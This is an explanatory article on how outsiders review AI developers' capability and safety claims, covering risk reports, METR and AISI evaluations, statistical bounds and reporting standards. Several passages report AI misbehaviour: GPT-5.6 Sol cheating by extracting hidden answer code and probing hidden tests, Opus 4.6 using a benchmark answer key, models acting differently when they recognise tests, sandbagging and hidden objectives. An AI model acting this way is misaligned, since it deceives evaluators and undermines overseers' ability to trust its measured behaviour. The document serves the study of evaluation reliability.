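# Public review of the evidence for AI capability and safety claims

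## What public review of an AI claim involves

In public evidentiary review, people other than a claim's maker examine the claim using evidence and reasoning that the public can at least partly see. Most claims about artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from the companies that build them. These claims are broadly of two kinds: capability claims, that a system can do a stated task, such as fixing a given set of software bugs, under stated conditions; and inability claims, that a system cannot do something dangerous, even when it or its user tries. Outsiders usually cannot check either kind, because the tests, the records and sometimes the system itself stay inside the company.

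### A risk report and its reviewer

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes reports that assess the risk its models pose and explain the reasoning. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on automated research and development (R&D). The worry is that AI systems could take over most of the work of advancing a technical field, including AI research, and speed it up so much that power shifts abruptly within or between countries, or that people lose control of the systems. Anthropic put the risk of a catastrophe by this route at "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to automating everything that R&D requires. Anthropic judged this from AI research, the field it understands best, and treated that field as an early proxy for the others.

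METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, published a review of that section in May 2026. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this and wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field.

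Public review of an AI claim involves three separate questions: whether the claim is true, whether the published evidence supports it, and whether an outsider can tell. METR's grading partly separates them. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR graded the overall risk claim "agree" on substance, "significant issues" on reasoning and "sufficient" on how clearly Anthropic had presented its information. The grade for clarity does not settle whether an outsider can tell, because METR had read a supplementary document that the public had not. METR also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out of the report.

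Weak evidence matters even when the conclusion is true, because Anthropic will have to make the same kind of argument about its next model, and an argument that comes out the same way whatever the model can do gives no warning. One of the company's internal test suites shows how this could happen. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model being equal to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic kept its conclusion and, with most of its other tests near their ceiling, relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. That may well have been reasonable, because a score above 0.6 doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job. It only removes one reason for thinking that it can't. But Anthropic was running out of such reasons. By August, it was writing about a stronger, unreleased model, which it calls Model 2, that it was less confident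 than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026).

### Visible and checkable

The evidence for a claim is visible when outsiders can see it. A claim is checkable when someone could find out that it is wrong, if it is, without the maker's cooperation. A claim can be checkable even if nobody has tried to check it. People who call for "transparency" often want claims to be checkable as well, but ask only for the evidence to be visible.

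Readers can see the score of 0.613, the threshold and a short description of the tasks, some of which are scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers have worked on. Outsiders cannot rerun the test because the tasks are private, and they cannot tell whether the threshold should have been, say, 0.5, because it rests on the judgement of the person who designed the suite. Readers could not check the survey results either. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model met the threshold, and METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question only because Anthropic said so in correspondence.

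Outsiders can also check some claims without seeing the evidence for them. Suppose Anthropic had published only the claim that Opus 4.6 cannot automate R&D in any key field. Because the model is on sale, a laboratory could have refuted the claim by getting the model to run a whole research programme, without asking Anthropic for anything. METR relied on roughly this check when it pointed to the months of public use. The check is weak because a lack of reported successes is evidence only to the extent that people have been trying and would say so if they succeeded, and someone who had automated something dangerous might prefer to keep quiet.

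For some claims, the public has access to both the test tasks and the model. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software engineering tasks. An outsider can buy access to the model and rerun the problems if Anthropic has identified the 45 and described the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and number of attempts in a test. Anthropic also wrote that Model 2 brought a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, but the public has no access to those tasks or to the model, which Anthropic said it had no plans to release.

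Giving an outside organisation access to internal evidence helps the public assess a company's claims, but only to a limited extent. In November 2026 METR reported on the pace of AI development inside Anthropic, after about eleven weeks with internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish of its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged the effect of these redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work." The public now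 has an outside estimate as well as the company's word, but it has to trust METR, which had to work from what Anthropic supplied.

Published research on AI safety has a similar gap. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) distinguishes between showing evidence and verifying it. Navaie coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping the aims and behaviour of capable AI systems acceptable to people. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but only one met the standard for disclosure. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central result. With ten papers and a single coder, this is only weak evidence (the confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8%), but it would be surprising if such checks were common.

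### Witnessing by report

Robert Boyle faced a version of this problem around 1660, when he wanted people to accept the results of experiments they had not seen. His air-pump, which drew the air out of a glass vessel, was costly and prone to leaks, and few people would ever see one. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe how he sought acceptance for his results. He performed trials in front of witnesses whose word carried weight, and he encouraged others to repeat them. He also wrote long reports, with engravings of the apparatus, incidental circumstances and accounts of failed trials, so that readers could picture the experiments without attending or repeating them. Shapin and Schaffer call this use of reports virtual witnessing.

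Boyle's experiments were hard for outsiders to see and to check. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes complained that the Royal Society's meetings were not really public, since the members controlled who came in. Few people managed to build pumps in the years that followed, and most of those who did had seen one at work or dealt with somebody who had, because the written account was not enough. Readers of a developer's report on its own tests have to give the same kind of trust, and they are worse off in one respect. Boyle's readers could at least try to build a pump, but nobody outside Anthropic can build a copy of Opus 4.6, and anyone who uses the released version does so on the company's terms.

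### Who takes part, and what they read

The developer builds the system, runs most of the tests and decides what to publish, so it both makes the claim and holds the evidence. A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests the system or reviews the developer's evidence. One such evaluator, METR, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, Scripps News reported, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, some of which goes into its own research. Government institutes do similar testing for the state; Britain started the first in 2023. Unlike an evaluator, a court can order a developer to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath, but only after somebody brings a case.

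Journalists choose what the public hears about. When Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, most of the coverage led with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their makers' intentions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* focused on the disclosure that Anthropic had run those chats without the filters for eleven months. Some people also read the report themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, worked through its 186 pages in his post *Anthropic Risk Report* and was moderately reassured, presuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Outside readers have to presume something like this because they cannot tell from the report whether it does.

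These people argue over four main kinds of document:

- A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 opens with a dated list of changes. On 10 February, for instance, Anthropic lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6% and reworded a reference to "all future models" above a certain capability as "all future frontier models", to match its earlier commitment. Readers can at least see what moved.
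- A risk report covers more than one release. Anthropic's takes in all of its models, including those that only its staff use, together with its security and safeguards, and the company expects to publish one every three to six months.
- A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in it.
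- A transcript is the log of what a model wrote and did in one run. It is the closest that a reader can usually get to having watched the test, and so the nearest modern equivalent of Boyle's circumstantial detail.

The evidentiary record of a claim is everything the claim rests on, published or not, including all of this material, the data and the methods.

### Expertise, secrecy and stakes

Expertise limits public review because the people who have to decide whether to believe a claim know less about the subject than the people who make or examine it. Reviewers can also lack the knowledge they need. METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy for other fields, but did not look into this deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, who follows these documents closely, found several of Anthropic's arguments about undetected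 misalignment hard to evaluate from outside.

The holder of a record may keep part of it secret. Anthropic says it redacts parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. All full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full text. Withholding information from attackers serves everyone, but protecting intellectual property mainly serves Anthropic, and a reader may not know which reason applies to a given redaction. One partial remedy is a redaction summary statement, in which a reviewer tells the public whether the withheld material mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has such a statement at the top.

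The stakes of a review are what people could lose depending on its verdict. The parties risk money and reputation. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported on its pace of development. Anthropic also held a general right to veto publication while METR was reviewing the February risk report, though it redacted nothing. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees access much like that of its own risk assessors, with the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Everyone else bears the harm if a false claim of safety stands. Navaie argues that the evidence should be stricter the more severe and irreversible the possible failure is. This seems right, but it conflicts with the need for secrecy, because the claims for which the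 public has most reason to want detailed evidence, such as those about weapons, are often the ones where the details could help an attacker.

### The order of a review

A full review has the following steps, though few disputes go through all of them.

1. Someone states the claim precisely enough for evidence to count against it: which model, which task, with what tools and how many attempts, and what result would show the claim to be false.
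2. The developer publishes a record that others can use to repeat or reanalyse the work.
3. For evidence that is too sensitive to publish, the developer arranges controlled access, which means that chosen reviewers see it under agreed terms.
4. Reviewers examine the claim by whatever method suits it. They test a claimed capability, look for defeaters in a safety argument, or reconstruct an incident from its logs.
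5. If the parties still disagree, they may take the question to a court or to some other hearing, such as the proposed science court, in which expert advocates would argue a disputed fact before expert judges.
6. Someone reaches a verdict, often knowing less about the matter than either side.
7. The developer answers the findings, and somebody outside looks at whether the answer is good enough. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March 2026 and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two reviews, one of the risk report as it stood and one that assumed the corrections it expected, and METR undertook to publish a third if the corrected report differed in ways that changed its opinion.

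## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

METR could examine Anthropic's reasons for calling the risk from automated R&D "very low", but it is hard to name a test result that would have contradicted this conclusion, because "very low" is not a specific level of risk. It helps to ask what would show a claim to be false before looking at the evidence for it. The answer depends on the kind of claim, and most claims about AI models are of five kinds.

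| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | One verified success | Nothing, unless the claim fixes the conditions and the number of attempts |
| The model does X at this rate | Enough trials to put the rate within a stated margin | Enough trials to put the rate outside that margin |
| The model cannot do X | No number of failed attempts | One verified success |
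| The model is not inclined to do X | Nothing completely, though long observation in real use supports it | The model doing X of its own accord, more often than the claim allows |
| The risk from X is below this level | Evidence on how often X would happen and how much harm it would do | Evidence that puts the risk above the level, provided the level is a number |

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes safety tests of what a model can do (its capabilities) from tests of what it is inclined to do (its propensities). Calling a model "safe" leaves unclear whether it cannot cause harm or is not inclined to. A model that almost always refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and anyone who trains away the refusals can use that ability.

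### What a success proves

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, published results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take humans 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first to do so. The three successes prove that the model can do this task under those conditions, and the seven failures are not evidence against that.

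AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and put no active defenders in its way. Because of these conditions, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, and could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Someone also has to check how the model succeeded. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that some questions came from a benchmark, found the answer key and used it (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, *The Evaluation Differential*, 2026). A correct answer found this way doesn't prove that the model can do the research.

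Three successes in ten are much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds. The usual exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 in 10, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were about 7%, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were about 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, for which the interval is about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap so much that these results alone don't show that the newer version was better at the task.

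### Why failures do not prove inability

AISI had a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. In April Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. In May the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so the April failure did not show a lasting limit on what Mythos Preview could do.

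A model that fails a test may pass it with a different setup. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Project Naptime then put the same model in a better harness, where it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Any failed attempt reflects a particular prompt, harness and budget, and nobody has a principled way of telling whether a better combination exists. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. An argument that a model can't do something also has to allow for what later training or new tools might add, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out.

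Developers have relied on arguments that a model is unable to do something. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) described these arguments as core to the safety cases written so far, and Google DeepMind has made one. Some inability claims can be established without counting a model's failures. For example, knowing how GPT-2 works and what it was trained on is enough to conclude that it cannot process audio.

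Some claims become easier to support when the developer narrows them. Barnett and Thiergart note that, for misuse by people, the testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous performance out of the model. If a strong team with privileged access fails, that is decent evidence that amateurs without such access will fail too. It is much weaker evidence about a state's hackers, or about a model that acts on its own initiative and may be able to use abilities the testers never found.

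### What a clean run leaves open

Testers can put a limit on how often something happens even if they never see it happen. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials come out clean is (1 − p)^n. When no trial fails, the lower end of the exact interval is zero, a limitation that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, so the useful number is the upper end. With 95% confidence, it is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

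(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. A bound of one in a million needs about 3 million clean trials. Failure rates this low still matter at scale, because a model that holds ten million conversations a day and fails once in a million will fail about ten times a day.

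When a medical trial detects no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to an AI test that finds no harmful answers, because a scoring rule that misses harmful answers will also produce that result.

The bound assumes independent trials, but trials often aren't independent because test writers produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred prompts then count as about 88 independent ones, and the bound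 rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur counts a hundred probes from an expert as one trial if each builds on the last.

A claim can also count the wrong unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can calculate the rate per prompt but not per response, which is the unit users receive.

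### When the model recognises the test

All of this arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls this a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks. The assumption fails if a model can tell a test from ordinary work and then behaves differently.

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's readings of its models' internal states, which contained signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but under 1% of real conversations. The most direct evidence they cite on whether recognition changes what a model does comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model took covert actions more often when the researchers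 suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes models controlling robots, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but poured the liquid anyway.

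In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer running its own tests counts how often the model mentions being tested, but warns that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of the test.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some kinds of claim more than others. A model that completes a network attack while knowing it is in a test is still capable of the attack. But a claim about how often a model does something in use becomes less certain, and a claim that the rate is below some threshold can be false. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example about scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of real ones. If recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%.

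Claims of inability are vulnerable to sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms in a test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal argument that testers cannot rule this out from a model's answers alone. A model that perceives finer differences than a weaker model can ignore the extra ones and answer exactly as the weaker model would. The weaker model cannot imitate the stronger one in the same way, because it cannot respond to differences it doesn't perceive. Thorough testing can therefore expose a model that lacks a distinction its testers can draw, but not one that perfectly imitates a weaker model. The proof does not establish how likely a perfect imitation is, and testers may well detect a clumsy one. But an argument for inability based only on behaviour has to assume that the model was cooperating.

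How strongly a pass supports the claim that a model is safe depends on how often an unsafe model would also pass. Suppose a safe model passes a test with probability 0.95, and an unsafe one, which often recognises the test and behaves safely during it, passes with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1.58. Someone who started at even odds would then put the probability that the model is safe at about 61%. If the unsafe model had only a 5% chance of passing, the same result would have raised that probability to 95%.

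Adding more tests may not help if their results aren't independent. Ten independent passes would take the same person from even odds to about 99%. But 0.6 might mean that six in ten unsafe models recognise every test and always pass, while the other four always fail. The first pass would then rule out the models that fail, and the next nine would provide no further evidence.

### Claims that something is absent

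Governments increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, or that its capacity to cause catastrophe is limited. In their May position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that tests of behaviour cannot establish either claim. A model that hides an objective throughout its evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They also surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and found none for which independent checkers had the access needed to verify every kind of claim it covers. The survey is weaker than the argument because they checked only four of the 21 against the primary text.

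They limit their conclusion, accepting that behavioural tests are often adequate where a property can be broken into testable parts and the consequences of error are moderate, as with demographic bias, robustness to specified inputs and narrow limits on capability. Their best example of a scheme that mostly keeps to such claims is Singapore's AI Verify, a public testing toolkit. For hidden objectives and deception, they also want evidence from inside the model. One source is the linear probe, a simple classifier used to detect a given concept in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but the researchers had access that outside checkers usually lack.

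The best reply is that evidence comes in degrees, and Kaur shows how to calculate the degree. For example, one hypothesis might be that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and another that it does so for 0.5%. If a test of 520 independent prompts produces no harmful answers, the odds in favour of the lower rate are multiplied by nearly 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3. A developer can do this calculation before running the test to see whether a clean result would be strong evidence.

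The same reasoning applies to hidden objectives, although nobody has good numbers for them. A model that conceals its objective perfectly will pass a behavioural test, but some models would conceal theirs badly, so a pass makes a badly concealed objective less likely. Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests cannot verify that a hidden objective is absent, but it doesn't follow that passing them is no evidence.

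The reply still needs an assumption about how tests relate to use. Kaur concedes that without one, a clean result on test prompts puts no upper bound on harm in deployment. Developers can make the assumption more plausible by making tests look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tried this with GPT-5.2 and found that the model recognized tests at rates within 2.6 times those in real use, much closer than with traditional tests. This should help with a model that reacts to obvious signs of a test, but not with one that would cause harm only when given an opportunity the simulation doesn't contain.

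Looking inside the model doesn't fully solve the problem either. Mahran extends the argument about sandbagging to probes, which cannot prove that something is absent if they give the same reading for two different internal states. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is a similar worry, that probes would only replace one kind of weak assurance with another. They would require three kinds of internal evidence to agree. If that proved unworkable, they would have governments narrow the claims that developers must substantiate.

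### A vague claim rewritten

Suppose a developer writes, "Model X cannot carry out cyberattacks on company networks." The sentence doesn't specify which version of the model, with what tools, or against what sort of network, so the developer could dismiss almost any counterexample as a different case. A claim that specified these details would be much harder to defend in that way.

- System: Model X, version 1.2, in a copy without refusal training, running in a harness that the developer has published.
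- Conditions: attempts to take over a simulated 32-step company network that has no active defenders, starting with access to the network and with a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.
- Threshold: the model completes fewer than 5% of attempts, with 95% confidence.
- Expiry: six months from publication, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its tools or the harness, or allows a larger budget.
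- Refuting observation: three or more completions in a set of ten independent attempts that an outside tester has announced beforehand.

The developer needs 59 attempts without a completion to support this claim, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. An outsider could refute it with far fewer attempts. If the true rate were 5%, three or more completions in ten attempts would happen only about 1% of the time. The April result for Mythos Preview would have been enough to refute the claim. One completion in the developer's 59 attempts would neither support nor refute it. The upper bound would rise to about 8%, so the developer would have to run more attempts or make a weaker claim.

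The expiry terms are based on what AISI observed. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a failure at that budget is poor evidence that it would fail with a larger one. The newer checkpoint also did what the April version had not.

The claim still assumes that the model was trying. The developer should state that assumption in the claim, along with the evidence for it, so that a reviewer can dispute it separately. The claim is also much narrower than the original sentence. To say anything about defended networks, or about a human attacker working with the model, the developer has to make a separate claim and test it.

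## Publishing a record that others can check

Outsiders can tell from the rewritten claim about Model X what result would refute it, but without a record of the 59 attempts, they have to take the developer's word that none produced a completion.

### What a stranger needs

Each item in a published record helps outsiders find a different kind of error. If the record gives the score of every run, they can recompute the average and the margin of error. If it includes the transcripts, they can also judge whether each run deserved its score. To rerun the test, they need the tasks, the harness and access to the same version of the model.

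| Item | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer tested one version and released another |
| Harness | Poor tools or too little memory made the model look weaker than it is |
| Elicitation | The testers stopped before they had found the model's best performance |
| Number of runs | A lucky or unlucky run passes for a typical one |
| Human baseline | A score looks low, although experts do no better |
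| Scoring rule | The result depends on how the testers counted doubtful runs |
| Exclusions | The testers dropped runs that would have changed the result |
| Transcripts | The model found the answer key or took some other shortcut |
| Uncertainty | A difference between two models is no larger than chance would produce |
| Who paid, and who approved the text | The tester had a reason to prefer one result, or someone else could block it |

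Omissions can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how three developers reported tests of chemical and biological knowledge in spring 2025. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Reed and colleagues note that their comparison is flawed because the experts took a harder version of a virology test than the model did.

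The same virology test shows how the format of a question can hide an improvement. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when asked to pick the single correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends asking for all the correct answers, which is much harder. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so most readers couldn't have known that the format mattered.

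### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended almost entirely on the scoring rule. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

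The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to score its work. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

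| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length. It cheats on four, and of the other six it solves three and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard the cheating runs. Tasks of this length could therefore be beyond the model's time horizon, within it or exactly at it, depending on the rule for counting cheating runs, even though nobody disputes what happened in any run.

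If METR had published only the 11.3 hours, readers would have concluded that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, the comparison that Transformer draws. They would not have learned that METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had evaluated with that harness. Nor could they have inferred the other two estimates from the confidence interval, which ends at 40 hours, below both. Such an interval accounts for chance variation in the results under a given scoring rule, but not for uncertainty about the rule.

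On its own, the figure of 270 hours would have suggested an enormous advance, to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, but METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons anywhere near that long. The 71-hour estimate for Sol discards the cheating runs, which left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The top of its interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work and almost 900 times the bottom. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom.

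METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. The lowest is a cautious estimate of what the model can do honestly, because cheating earns no credit. But a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it, so it would not be cautious to use the lowest value as evidence of what the model can't do.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI R&D possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Anyone checking this conclusion therefore needs those benchmark scores more than the three time horizons.

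METR's own record also has gaps. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" version, but METR does not specify which one produced the three values. It also leaves out the number of runs and who paid for the work. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so readers would need the prompts to judge how much of the cheating came from the model's own tendencies. METR does disclose that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. It did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

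### Standards for reporting tests

Medicine has long had standard checklists for reporting clinical trials. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for system cards that report chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Most of the criteria correspond to items in the table of errors above, and others concern how the developer interpreted the results. For example, the developer should give a sample question and answer, state in advance which scores would rule a danger in or out, and disclose how much time it had to interpret the results before release. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer may leave it out and publish a statement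 from an independent body that has seen it.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the three reports from spring 2025. Two reviewers independently assessed most of the tests, all three reviewers resolved any disagreements, and they invited the companies to object before finalizing the results. OpenAI's o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

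Some of this would be easy to improve, because at least one of the three companies had already met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full. None met the other seven. No report included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the conditions under which its conclusions would be false. Anthropic, for instance, described one private test only as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps to making them, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. The companies could not have followed STREAM, because it came out after their reports. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

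Companies can ignore a voluntary checklist, but a scientific conference can reject a paper that breaks its rules. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues asked NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to use this power. They argue that the claims with the greatest consequences tend to have the least reproducible evidence. A paper on image recognition usually comes with code, a trained model and a fixed set of test images, whereas a claim that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons may come with a few paragraphs and no protocol.

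Under this proposal, researchers would list each safety claim in a paper, together with the evidence needed to evaluate it. For each claim, they would specify the model version, environment and components they tested, and the remaining uncertainty. They would also have to provide the prompts, scoring rules and version identifiers, and give confidence intervals for every numerical safety claim. Evidence would be public by default, but a confidential panel would review any that was too dangerous to publish. If not even a panel could see the evidence, researchers could mention the claim as context but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

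The rules would cover papers on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and papers that report tests for certain dangerous capabilities, whatever the model's size. NeurIPS would start by adding five questions to its author checklist. In the second year it would test the confidential panel on at most five papers, and in the third it would add public labels and penalties, up to rejection.

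One objection is that AI companies would publish their safety claims elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company report lacks. This may be true of research papers, but Anthropic published its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low in its own risk report, and METR published its conclusions about Sol in a post. NeurIPS referees neither, so the proposal would mainly affect the research that such documents cite.

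Another objection is that a reproducible test may not predict how a model will behave in use. A second laboratory that repeats a test the model recognises may get the same misleading result. The proposal requires authors to disclose this uncertainty so that readers can at least trace it. That seems right, but reproducing a safety result is still weaker confirmation than reproducing an ordinary measurement.

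### Audits of what developers publish

Three groups have scored AI companies on what they publish, and they disagree about who does well because they measure different things.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. After the companies had a chance to respond, the average score rose by 9.71 points.

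The final average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a model worked out an answer or repeated one from its training data.

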